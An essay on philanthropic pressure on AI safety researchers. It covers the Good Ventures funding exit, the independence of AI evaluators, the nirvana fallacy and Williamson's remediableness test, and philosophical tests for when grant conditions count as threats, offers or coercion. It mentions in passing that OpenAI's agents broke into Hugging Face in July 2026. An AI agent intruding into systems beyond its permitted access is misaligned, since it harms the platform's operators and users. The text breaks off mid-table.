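# Choosing a realistic counterfactual for judging philanthropic pressure on AI safety researchers

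## Funder pressure in AI safety and why judging it needs a comparison

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems under human control and prevent them from doing large-scale harm. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to read their internal workings, and study how training shapes their behaviour. Policy researchers work on laws, standards and audits. AI companies employ many of these researchers, and a small number of philanthropic funders pay for much of the work done elsewhere. Private donors have funded the field almost from the start. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field back to a small group of donors and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. They count its closeness to major donors among the reasons for its rise.

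Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. It went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes from Facebook. Public estimates from August 2026 give this picture of spending on AI safety:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
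| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Best guess, probably too high |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60M | $350M | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Guess from $130M in grants so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | Its own stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M | Middle of its announced range, $20–40M |

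The 2025 column is rough as well. Coefficient's $400 million includes only the grants it publishes, so the true figure may be higher. Some money may also appear twice where one funder gives through another. Even so, Coefficient supplied about three quarters of what these five funders gave in 2025.

Its figure of $1 billion for 2026 is hard to believe. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient was on track in September to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, with about half going to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Reid (2026), writing for Coefficient in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, confirms the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. That leaves roughly $1 billion for everything else, including farm animal welfare, scientific research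 and biosecurity.

The newer money also ties the field more closely to the companies it studies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI valuations. The OpenAI Foundation and donors who work at AI companies are obviously exposed too.

People who depend on so few funders might shape their work to please them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which had a $36 million grant from Coefficient. TNW reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended the arrangement by saying that governments move slowly and that, with AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

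Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, is much less satisfied. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, wants AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman objects that many of its members grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. He measures evaluators against real independence, while Berger compares them with companies checking themselves, so the two could agree on every fact about the grants and still disagree about whether the situation is bad.

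### How a funder's wishes reach a researcher

Funder pressure here means any effect of a funder's known or guessed wishes on what a researcher studies, publishes or says, whether or not the funder intends it. It can occur in three ways.

Selection is the simplest mechanism. A funder backs people whose views and topics it already likes, and the field fills up with them, without anyone having to change their mind or keep quiet about what they think. Few people make these choices. A grantmaker who had just left Coefficient guessed in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though they spent only twenty minutes on the estimate. Grantmakers also write calls for proposals, think up organisations that ought to exist and look for founders, so much of the selection happens before anyone applies.

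Steering affects researchers who already have a grant or are close to getting one. A grantmaker can ask for a budget that expands one project and shrinks another, shorten the grant, make its second half depend on milestones, or suggest a hire the applicant had not considered. Much of this is ordinary, often good advice, but it is harder to turn down when it comes from the only likely source of next year's salaries.

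Researchers may also censor themselves by guessing what a funder would dislike and avoiding it, without anyone saying anything. When the motive is fear of a penalty, this is a chilling effect. Self-censorship is the hardest route to study because a paper that nobody wrote leaves no rejected application or awkward email. It can also happen without a domineering funder. The same former grantmaker warned that a badly worded message from someone in that job can carry far more weight than the sender meant it to.

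### The Good Ventures exit

All three routes appear in one well-documented episode. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. The foundation said it had expanded too fast, each new area took up its leaders' time and energy, and it wanted to concentrate on work they felt more bought into. It added that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

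Berger, who already ran Open Philanthropy, shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He apologised to the grantees who had lost out and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

The forum post *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* pointed out later that year that neither organisation had published a list of what it was dropping. Readers pieced together a list that included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. It also seemed to include parts of the rationalist community, the network around the website LessWrong, where a lot of early thinking about AI risk took place. So most of the known cuts had little to do with AI safety in the narrow sense, but the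 last two came close to it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong's parent organisation Lightcone Infrastructure, was the most persistent critic. He accepted that donors may drop a topic, but objected that Good Ventures had in practice blacklisted a loosely defined set of people and associations, so that an organisation with one disfavoured project might lose funding for all its others. If he is right, people probably censor themselves much more than they would under a clear rule, because they can't tell what would lose them funding.

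Moskovitz replied that broad strokes had been necessary because he could not get to know everyone. He also declined to explain individual decisions, because in his experience every detail started another fight, and said he would rather be "less legible". That preference is understandable in a donor, but it left grantees guessing at his reasons.

Then came the admission that critics still bring up. "There is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions," Moskovitz wrote, adding that this was not what he had been aiming for and that he would try to mitigate it. (The discussion thread now shows his account as anonymous, but the same comment is on his own profile.)

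Moskovitz's admission was only about the feelings of Open Philanthropy's staff, whom he had just distinguished from the organization, and he was taking Habryka's word for those feelings. So he conceded only that his decisions had probably made the staff more cautious. That caution could easily reach grantees, since applicants talk to the staff, but he offered no direct evidence that it had. Berger agreed that staff would lose a non-trivial share of the grants they thought most valuable, but left open whether the change was "huge", as Habryka claimed.

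Good Ventures partly reversed course on 1 October 2025. Open Philanthropy said the foundation would again consider grants on digital minds, and would look case by case at a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, including research on humanity's long-run future. Open Philanthropy did not regard this as a huge change, because it was by then working more with other donors. The update did not mention insects or wild animals.

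In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced a platform on which donors share grant applications and pay expert evaluators. No participant can veto another's grants. His provisional list of funders included Moskovitz, at about $5 million for the first round. Two years earlier, Habryka had publicly told Moskovitz that his giving, taken as a whole, was bad for the world. So criticising this donor does not always lead to a permanent break with him. I doubt this would reassure a junior researcher much, because Habryka was already well known and Tallinn had offered the platform $10 million if others matched it.

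### What insiders report

Abraham Rowe, who has worked at charities inside and outside effective altruism, described in March 2025 how readily organisations in the movement defer to funders. One had made a major strategic change based on about three sentences of feedback, without first talking to the funder or anyone else. Another seemed to have done much the same. Funders had pushed through projects that everyone else involved thought were a bad idea. Twice, leaders of organisations told him they did not fully understand a funder's argument but had moved a long way towards it because the funder had thought about the matter a lot.

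Rowe also thought that a dominant funder hears too little bad news, since a single clumsy conversation could cost a whole organisation its jobs.

Luke Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, had given a very different account a few months earlier. He wrote that grantees often disagreed with the funder and with each other, and that the funder had supported hundreds of people who rejected some basic premise of its work, such as the premise that AI poses catastrophic risks. He thought that people in the field criticised the leading AI companies too rarely. When some readers doubted that grantees criticised the companies much at all, he posted about thirty links a colleague had collected to examples from staff and grantees.

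A reader questioned two of the names, and Muehlhauser's colleague checked again. Two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, did not belong on the list because Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. Muehlhauser defended a third entry, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, saying that Open Philanthropy had funded the center in the past.

He called the list a convenience sample, a set of cases gathered because they were easy to find. Even with its two errors, the list refutes the claim that nobody funded by this money dares to criticise an AI company. It doesn't show how many grantees held back, or what happened to the critics when their grants came up for renewal. It also concerns criticism of AI companies, while the more worrying question is whether grantees can criticise the donor. Habryka had already granted that attacking OpenAI was fairly safe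 by then, and he accepted that Open Philanthropy worked happily with its own critics, but he thought people had reason to fear Good Ventures.

Rowe's stories make it very likely that some organisations defer too much to funders. But he picked them because they were striking, and he kept them vague to protect the people involved, so others can't check them. He labelled the piece low-confidence. The stories also cover effective altruism in general, and he guessed that groups working on catastrophic risks were franker with funders than those in animal welfare or global health.

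People raised a further problem in the replies, which is that organisations may defer to a funder because of its power or out of respect. An organisation that changes its plans after three sentences from a funder may have done so out of fear or because the funder was right. Outsiders can't tell which, and perhaps the organisation can't either, since people who do something for money tend to find reasons to believe in it.

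Better evidence would come from following similar researchers with and without the funding and checking whether their topics and public statements diverge over time. Neither Rowe nor Muehlhauser had evidence like this.

### Compared with what?

Even complete evidence on behaviour would not settle whether funders apply too much pressure, because "too much" implies a comparison with some other situation where there is less. A counterfactual is what would have happened to the researcher or the field without the funding in question. It is a prediction, so it can be wrong. A baseline is whatever one compares the funded situation with. It can be a counterfactual, a moral standard such as what a decent funder owes its grantees, or an ideal that exists nowhere.

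Rowe's own baseline was other charities, where in his experience people treat funders as useful outsiders whose opinions on the work count for little. The head of one organisation with mostly outside funding was astonished by his stories and could recall no funder proposing a major change of course. But they added that big aid charities elsewhere constantly change their programmes to pursue new funding. Compared with those charities, effective altruism looks less unusual.

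The Good Ventures exit shows how much the choice of comparison can change the judgment. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost funding in several of the areas Good Ventures abandoned. It was clearly worse off than it had been the month before, but probably better off than if Good Ventures had never funded such work, since the money had supported much of its work over the previous eighteen months, including publications on shrimp and farmed insects. The second comparison is less certain because building up a team and then losing its funding has costs that never starting would have avoided.

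The force of a funder's threat to leave depends on what the organisation could get elsewhere. An answer to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* reported that another donor, The Navigation Fund, had committed to sustaining the organisation's insect work through 2026. Its other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding, and its digital sentience work had some replacement money but no long-term commitments. If Good Ventures had wanted to influence what the organisation said, a threat to leave would have had little force on insects once The Navigation Fund stepped in, but more on digital minds.

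This comparison is hard to make, though, because nobody choosing a research topic in June 2024 could be sure that a replacement would appear, and people act on the alternatives they expect. The replacement may also have appeared because Good Ventures left, which is what the foundation said it hoped for. And a researcher who gave up on digital minds that summer would have seen funding for the topic reopen about fifteen months later.

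The exit fails when judged against an imagined patron who pays for everything without influencing anything, but so would any real donor's decision. Economists use the term "nirvana fallacy" for rejecting a real arrangement merely because it falls short of an unavailable ideal.

A moral baseline gives yet another answer. Moskovitz wrote that he wanted "agency over our grants", and that he did not want to discover he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. If donors owe nobody the next grant, Good Ventures wronged no one by leaving, whatever the effect on people's research. But donors might still owe proper notice. One forum reader compared the situation to mass layoffs, where American employers have to give more warning because so many people will be looking for the same jobs at once. On that view, if Good Ventures was at fault, it was for leaving too quickly.

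Moskovitz attributed his apparent power over Open Philanthropy to its lack of other donors for the "weird" causes, and said he hoped it would find some. In the same discussion, Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had repeatedly discouraged him from working on projects to bring in more funders. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear it might have done so. If Habryka is right, Open Philanthropy helped create the poor alternatives that make its own grants look good by comparison.

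## The ideal independent patron and the nirvana fallacy

The idea of the nirvana fallacy comes from an argument about who should pay for research. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in invention, so the government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" would have to finance it. A philanthropic foundation is one such agency. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Harold Demsetz objected that Arrow had examined the market closely but had barely examined what would replace it.

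Demsetz thought many economists condemned existing arrangements for falling short of an ideal, and he called this the nirvana approach. He preferred a "comparative institution" approach, which compares real, flawed arrangements that could do the job. For AI safety funding, the ideal is an independent patron, an imagined funder who pays for all the work without influencing it.

### Demsetz's three errors

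Demsetz listed three errors that the nirvana approach encourages, one of which he called the "grass is always greener" fallacy. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, likens it to a skating judge watching one contestant and giving the prize to the other. As Demsetz acknowledged, Arrow discussed some problems with government funding in his last few paragraphs, but Arrow didn't reconsider his verdict on the market.

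A critic of AI safety funders makes this mistake by arguing that researchers adapt their work to one foundation's tastes, so the field would be healthier if governments paid. Evidence about the foundation can't support the claim about governments without evidence of how governments choose topics. People can also make the reverse error by assuming that the alternative is worse. One writer on LessWrong would rather the field had no funding than public funding, because of the incentives public money creates. Another thought there was little evidence that public money would be worse than private.

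The free lunch fallacy is ignoring what an improvement would cost. Arrow complained that the economy lacked markets for certain contracts that would let inventors pass their risks to people more willing to bear them. Demsetz replied that some of these contracts did exist and that creating the others would cost something. If the cost exceeds the benefit, going without them isn't wasteful. He made a similar point about insurance, which leaves some risks uncovered because insured people take less care. That doesn't make insurance inefficient, just as leaving iron ore in the ground doesn't make mining inefficient when the ore costs too much to dig up.

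Critics could reasonably ask AI safety funders to explain every refusal, send every proposal to outside experts and guarantee salaries for ten years. Each of these would probably reduce funder pressure, but each has drawbacks. Explanations take up the time of the few dozen grantmakers in the field. The outside experts would often be the applicant's rivals or grantees of the same funder, because the field is so small. And a foundation that has promised someone ten years of salary can't give the same money to a better group that appears in year three.

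An organisation that avoids a funder to stay independent can leave others more dependent on that funder. Habryka wrote in 2024 that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Alignment Research Center had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest. As a result, he said, a huge share of the money from other donors had gone to these two, which concentrated decisions about everyone else's funding at Open Philanthropy. He gave no figures, so it's hard to know how large the effect was.

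The remaining error Demsetz identified is the "people could be different" fallacy. Arrow counted risk aversion and the carelessness of insured people among the reasons the market falls short. Demsetz answered that any arrangement has to work with people who have these traits. Government employees also dislike risk, and politicians are especially averse to losing office.

Some complaints about funders depend on better people in this way. They assume a donor who doesn't mind paying for attacks on himself, or researchers who say what they think whatever the consequences. Moskovitz did mind, and a replacement would have dislikes of his own. Ozzie Gooen, founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, wrote in the replies to Rowe's *On deference to funders* (2025) that he suspected the biggest donors to effective altruism often hold quite different values from its most committed members,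 and give to its causes because they are the closest available match to those donors' values.

Still, a funding arrangement can change how much courage people need. A researcher with two years of salary in the bank risks less by criticising a donor than a researcher whose grant ends next month. Demsetz's objection therefore doesn't rule out a complaint about short grants, as long as the critic accounts for the drawbacks of longer ones.

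### Williamson's test

Oliver Williamson, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on how people organise transactions, gave the comparative approach a stricter form, which he called the remediableness criterion. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient if nobody can describe a better feasible one and put it in place with an expected net gain, after counting the cost of the change.

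Let A be the value of the existing arrangement, B the value of the alternative once it is up and running, and C the cost of switching. The existing arrangement fails the test only if

B − C > A.

A popular proposal is that organisations should depend less on one donor. Berger supported it when he announced Good Ventures' exit on behalf of Open Philanthropy. Suppose every AI safety grantee followed it by refusing to take more than half its budget from Coefficient.

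By public estimates for 2025, Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety and the four next-largest funders gave a combined $125 million. If those four gave no more, Coefficient could give only $125 million under the new rule, and the total would fall from $525 million to $250 million. The gain in independence seems unlikely to be worth losing half the field's money.

The result is very different with the estimates for 2026. The other four expect to give about $730 million, against a probably exaggerated $1 billion from Coefficient, so the same rule would cut the total from $1.73 billion to $1.46 billion, about 16%. This calculation is crude because it ignores smaller donors and assumes that money can move freely between grantees. It also counts the OpenAI Foundation's money as independent, which it plainly isn't for a group that evaluates OpenAI. Still, it shows that a reform can fail Williamson's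 test one year and come close to passing it the next, even if the main funder behaves the same way.

Williamson devised the criterion because policy analysts counted every friction in private markets and assumed that governments had none. He wanted people to treat public, private and nonprofit organisations alike, "warts and all". So anyone who uses the criterion to defend a foundation has to count the foundation's flaws as carefully as those of its rivals.

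He also allowed critics to rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to a better arrangement are unfair. For example, an established firm's past investments may be a fair reason to delay a better replacement, but predatory behaviour towards competitors is not. If AI safety has few donors because few rich people worry about AI, Coefficient can fairly cite the lack of alternatives in its defence. That defence fails if Habryka is right that its staff discouraged him from bringing in more funders.

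### The bias towards what exists

The obvious objection is that Williamson's test favours whatever already exists. Under his formula, a better alternative still loses if its advantage is smaller than the cost of switching. Suppose two research fields have identical people and problems, but one began with a single big foundation and the other with ten small ones. If merging and splitting foundations are both expensive, both fields pass the test. The label "efficient" then reflects each field's history more than how well its arrangement funds research.

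The burden of proof makes this worse because a critic has to describe the alternative and estimate its gains, while the funder holds the records of who applied and why they failed. The best evidence against the funder may be research that nobody dared to propose, which leaves no record. A critic may therefore fail to prove a net gain only because they lack the data.

Peter Leeson takes the logic much further in *Logic is a Harsh Mistress*. He argues that if people always do the best they can within their constraints, every institution ever observed is efficient, including those of North Korea. He accepts this conclusion, though he admits that most economists won't. On his definition, no funder could run an inefficient programme, so efficiency is no use as a standard for judging one.

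Williamson doesn't go that far, because his presumption can be rebutted. But it is easy to drift toward Leeson's position. Demsetz only supposed, for the sake of argument, that the missing contracts cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute turns this supposition into the claim that their absence is a "market success", which can't be supported without measuring the costs. Similarly, the fact that nobody has built a better funder for AI safety is only weak evidence that nobody could.

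Demsetz's own work shows how hard it is to be even-handed. In a famous 1967 article he compared land that a community holds in common with private property, and concluded that private property was better. The legal scholar Daniel Cole, in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013), objects that Demsetz spent most of the article on the costs of getting the community to agree on rules for its land. He assumed that every member would have to consent, which made those costs very high, and he made no effort to estimate what it would cost to convert the land to private property. Cole regards this as a perfect example of the nirvana approach. (Demsetz wrote it two years before he condemned that approach, so he didn't break a rule he had already announced.)

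Cole adds that Demsetz may still have been right about private property, because an incomplete comparison can lead to a true conclusion. In the funding debate, someone who lists every pressure on a company scientist but describes a foundation grant only as "support" repeats Demsetz's mistake, even if they believe their comparison is realistic.

Following the legal scholar Neil Komesar, Cole also describes how people can repeat this kind of mistake. They see a market fail and call for government, then see government fail and call for markets. Something similar could happen in AI safety. Worries about research paid for by AI companies are a reason to want philanthropic money, and worries about philanthropists are now a reason to want something else. Unless people properly assess the drawbacks of that alternative, they will probably have the same argument about it in a few years.

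### What an ideal can do

Ideals can still be useful. In a passage reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Demsetz allowed that an analyst might use an ideal as a standard, measuring how far each practical option falls short of it and choosing the one with the smallest shortfall. Ronald Coase, whose work on transaction costs inspired much of this literature, was warier. In a passage that Cole quotes, Coase granted that thinking about an optimal system may suggest improvements, but judged that "in general its influence has been pernicious" because it distracts economists from how real alternatives would work.

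The case for ideals is stronger than either of them allowed, first because finding a defect is different from recommending a cure. A doctor can be right to diagnose a disease that has no cure. In *Comparative Institutional Evaluation, or How Not to Do Political Philosophy*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher Daniel Shapiro mocks Ronald Beiner, a critic of liberalism who refused to offer an alternative. Beiner had written, "My job as a theorist is to criticize the prevailing social order," and Shapiro calls this a whopping example of the nirvana fallacy. But Shapiro objects to the step from "this institution is unjust" to "abolish or reform it", and Beiner doesn't take that step in the lines Shapiro quotes.

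Shapiro's argument is stronger when a critic does want change. Such a critic has to name an alternative and identify a process that would make it work better. Proposing "more funders" isn't enough, for example, if the new ones would all consult the same few advisers.

David Estlund's *Utopophobia* (2020) gives ideals a deeper defence, arguing that a moral standard can be correct even if people will never live up to it. If a donor could pay for work that criticises him but never will, his unwillingness is no excuse. So "people could be different" is often a valid point in a moral judgement, though it is an error in a forecast. Estlund doesn't conclude that people should build institutions as if everyone will behave well. Demsetz's argument bears mainly on what a grantee should prepare for, which is a separate question from what a donor ought to do.

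A. John Simmons, in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), argues that reformers need an ideal because they must know where their reforms lead. The best available next step may block a better one later. Suppose AI safety groups could either quickly replace half of Coefficient's money with gifts from staff at AI companies, or spend several hard years building a base of many small donors. The quick option might well look better in next year's budgets. But it might also make the field so dependent on AI fortunes that nobody ever builds the small-donor base.

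Amartya Sen takes the opposite view in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He argues that people can rank two options without knowing what a perfect one would look like, just as they can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the tallest. Knowing the ideal does not settle the ranking either. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture contains more red.

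Sen's wine example is a serious problem for Demsetz's measuring standard, because the option that looks closest to the ideal can be worse than one further away. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved more generally that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others can make things worse.

Funders could easily run into this problem. The ideal independent patron gives no instructions and has no power over the next grant. A real funder might move towards that ideal by giving no feedback, while keeping the power to end the funding. Its grantees would then have to guess what it wanted, and they might censor themselves more than they did when it told them. Moskovitz's wish to be "less legible" carries this risk.

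Sen seems right that choosing between two options doesn't require imagining a perfect one. Simmons's worry about dead ends is valid, but reformers can address it by comparing where each path is likely to lead over ten years, which doesn't require a perfect endpoint either. The ideal patron still helps people notice that something is wrong, and that the best available option may be a bad one.

### Trust in evaluators and the worse-funder reply

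Both standards appear in the current argument about AI evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether a reasonable outsider would see an evaluator as free from undue influence. He doesn't demand perfect independence, and he thinks that nobody can measure independence in absolute terms and that an evaluator can't simply declare it. He supports his test with METR's conflict-of-interest policy, under which staff write down every potential conflict in an assessment and ask whether publishing the details would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust" in it.

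METR wrote that question for assessments by particular members of staff, where a manager can often give the work to somebody else. Bak-Coleman, after mapping the ties between the field's evaluators, donors and AI companies, applies it to most of the field, for which there are few replacements. He can still reasonably ask it, but a "no" leaves the public with evaluators it can't fully trust and no obvious substitute.

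Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators were "Cleaner Futures". The example is effective, but largely because of what people already think of oil companies. The Cochrane review of medical research he links to is better evidence. It compared real studies and found that those sponsored by drug and device makers reached favourable conclusions more often than the rest. He offers no such comparison for AI evaluators, and a foundation whose donor holds AI shares is a step further from the product than a drug company testing its own drug. He would answer, fairly, that public trust depends on how the arrangement looks as well as on how people behave.

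The argument that other money may be worse was around well before his post. In a March 2025 reply to Rowe, Gooen accepted that Open Philanthropy's power was a significant problem and thought that spreading funding more widely could help. But he warned that the extra money "could come from worse funders, and then incentives decline". He hoped that the existing funders would improve or that other very good ones would appear. He was warning about what could happen and didn't name any worse funders or show how they would behave.

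Habryka, a critic of Open Philanthropy, made a similar point about company money in 2024. He wrote that the big AI companies were the field's other main employers and funders, and that their money didn't have great incentives either. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a charitable fund, makes the same case at more length in *The case for independent AI safety funding*, arguing that companies have reasons to speed up AI development for their investors and to prefer safety measures that improve their finances. This is plausible, though the fund was also arguing for donations to funds like itself.

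Muehlhauser wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2024 that Good Ventures, the main donor, was among the most open and flexible of the AI funders the organisation advised. This comparison is useful if true, but Good Ventures provided most of his employer's funding, and outsiders had no way to check the claim. The comparison also left out funders who didn't take Open Philanthropy's advice, and they might have been more flexible still.

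Bak-Coleman and the forum writers can all be right, since a bad funder can still be better than every rival. The reply that other funders are worse is relevant to someone who wants to replace Coefficient, but it doesn't show that the public should trust the evaluators Coefficient pays for.

### Which standard fits which decision

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a legislator thinks a new AI model is as likely to be safe as dangerous, then learns that an evaluator has passed it. If an evaluator under no pressure would pass 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, its pass should raise the legislator's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to about 83%. If funder pressure leads the evaluator to pass 60% of dangerous models, confidence should rise only to about 61%. If the company's own testers would pass 80% of dangerous models, a pass from them should raise confidence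 to about 54%.

In this example the funded evaluator is better than the company, but its verdict is still weak evidence. Proving that the company's testers are worse would not change the 61%. Someone deciding how far to trust a finding therefore needs an absolute standard such as Bak-Coleman's, and the unpressured evaluator is a helpful reference point even if no such evaluator exists.

Reformers need the comparison as well. They can use an ideal to identify what to worry about, but they have to show that a particular change would help and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Small changes often have the best chance. When Muehlhauser defended Good Ventures, a forum user called Jason argued that such an important funder should be fairly open about what it wouldn't support, so that people could plan around it. He didn't criticise Good Ventures for declining to fund some work. Muehlhauser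 then disclosed on behalf of Open Philanthropy that Good Ventures had decided not to fund some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, although the boundaries were fuzzy. This gave people planning such work information they needed, without anyone having to find a new funder.

Comparing a grant with an ideal independent patron doesn't help a researcher decide whether to take it, because she can't choose that patron. If her other options are a job at an AI company or no funding, she has to work out what she could study and say under all three. She should also consider how much trust she might lose by taking the grant, which matters more if she plans to evaluate AI companies than if she plans to prove theorems. The legislator may be right to discount what she publishes with the grant even if she is right to take it.

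## When a condition on a grant is a threat, an offer or a wrong

Suppose a funder tells a researcher, "We'll fund you only if you publish nothing about our donor's investments in AI companies." She could take this as an offer to pay for her silence or as a threat to withhold the money if she speaks, because the condition covers both cases.

Philosophers usually use a baseline to tell threats from offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that one compares the baseline with the outcome the recipient likes less. The proposal is a threat if that outcome is worse for the recipient than the baseline, and an offer if it is not. A robber's victim will get hurt if she keeps her wallet, and people can normally keep their wallets without getting hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who doesn't pay a travel agent gets no holiday, but people don't normally get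 holidays for free, so the agent is making an offer.

The outcome the researcher likes less is speaking freely without the money. Two invented cases show how much the baseline matters. In the first, an applicant who has never had money from this funder learns that a grant would come with the silence clause. In the second, a grantee who has relied on the funder's grants for five years, and uses them to pay four staff, learns that her next renewal depends on the same clause.

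### Nozick's two baselines

Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion" began the modern debate. He took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" is ambiguous, since people can expect something because it usually happens or because it ought to happen. The predictive baseline is what would probably have happened without the proposal, and the moral baseline is what should have happened.

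Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer on the predictive baseline, because the slave would otherwise get his usual beating, but a threat on the moral baseline, because nobody should beat him or own him. Nozick thought that when the two baselines give different answers, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral baseline, on which he isn't beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

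The same rule can favour the predictive baseline. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses Nozick's example of a drug dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 but now also demands an unpleasant task. Morally, the dealer should sell him nothing. But the addict prefers the usual sale, so that is the baseline, and the new demand is a threat.

The grantee's position is similar to the addict's. The funder may not owe her a renewal, but she had good reason to expect one, so under Nozick's rule the condition is a threat. The applicant had no right to a grant and little reason to expect one, so for her the condition is an offer.

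The contrast is less sharp if expectations come in degrees. Suppose the funder renews 90% of its grants and accepts 10% of first applications, and that speaking out reduces either chance to zero. The grantee then loses 90 percentage points and the applicant 10. The applicant would also sometimes count as coerced under a test from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, which Zimmerman quotes. Lyons counted an offer as coercive if the recipient is reluctant to do what is asked in return and knows she would have got the benefit on easier terms had the chance to trade never come up. That would cover an applicant who finds out that the funder had approved her grant before anyone thought of the silence clause.

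The slave case shows a more serious flaw in the predictive baseline. If a funder put the clause in every grant for ten years, people would come to expect it, and under that baseline it would stop being a threat just because it was routine.

Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. A university handout on his article, *Coercion* (2026), gives the example of an employer that says it will close if the union wins a vote. This is a threat if the employer would rather stay open even then, and a warning if it would close anyway and only wants people to know. The case is harder to classify when the employer would close anyway but announces it to sway the vote.

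If Moskovitz didn't intend a chilling effect, Good Ventures didn't threaten anyone in Nozick's sense when it dropped its causes. A nervous grantee might still have reacted much as they would to a threat.

### Frankfurt's subtraction baseline

Harry Frankfurt objected that a shopkeeper who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected but is only making them a poorer offer. A second handout from the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026), sets out his alternative, the subtraction baseline, which is what would have happened if the person making the proposal had never intervened.

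Without the funder, the applicant has no grant, so the proposal is an offer. The grantee's case depends on how far back one removes the funder's involvement, which the idea of subtraction doesn't by itself settle. If one removes only the renewal proposal, her grant ends on the agreed date, and the proposal is again an offer. If one removes all five years of the funder's involvement, she might now have a permanent university post, or she might have left research long ago.

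Frankfurt allowed that refusing someone a benefit can be a threat if the proposer has her "in his power". This requires that she can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, that she needs it to avoid a serious decline in her welfare, and that he demands an unfair or improper price. The grantee could easily meet the first two conditions if nobody else funds her topic and the salaries run out in three months. Silence about the donor's investments looks like an improper price, since it protects his interests and does nothing for the research. But an applicant with no savings and no other prospects could also meet all three conditions, while a grantee with a standing job offer would not. On this part of Frankfurt's account, the researcher's dependence matters, whether or not she has a history with the funder.

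Zimmerman thought Frankfurt was wrong to make an improper price a requirement for coercion. He borrowed an example from Lyons in which a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and his cause is just, but Zimmerman still considered the threat coercive. If he is right, a funder who renews a grant only if the grantee doesn't publish instructions for a dangerous weapon may also be coercing the grantee, even though the funder has a very good reason.

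Frankfurt's standard for full coercion was much stricter. He thought a threat coerces someone only if it works through a desire that she can't resist and doesn't want to be moved by. By that standard, a grantee who thinks about her staff's salaries and reluctantly signs still makes her own decision and is responsible for it. Hardly any grant conditions would be coercive in this sense.

### Wertheimer's two-part test

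Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) made the moral baseline central. On his test, a proposal is coercive only if the proposer threatens to make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

In *Just Bargains*, Gauthier describes some of Wertheimer's cases. A lifeguard who demands a large payment before rescuing a swimmer is coercing him, because lifeguards owe swimmers a rescue. A doctor who tells a patient with gangrene that she must choose between amputation and likely death also leaves her no reasonable choice, but he isn't coercing her, because he isn't proposing to wrong her.

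By this test the funder doesn't coerce the applicant, however desperate she is, unless it owes her a grant without the clause. The grantee's case is harder because, although five years of funding don't automatically give her a right to a sixth, the funder may have told her to plan on renewal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* leaves open whether breaking a promise would count as making someone worse off than she ought to be. If it does, the verdict depends on whether she has a reasonable alternative.

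| Test | Applicant | Grantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's predictive baseline | Offer, if her chances were slim | Threat, if renewal was likely |
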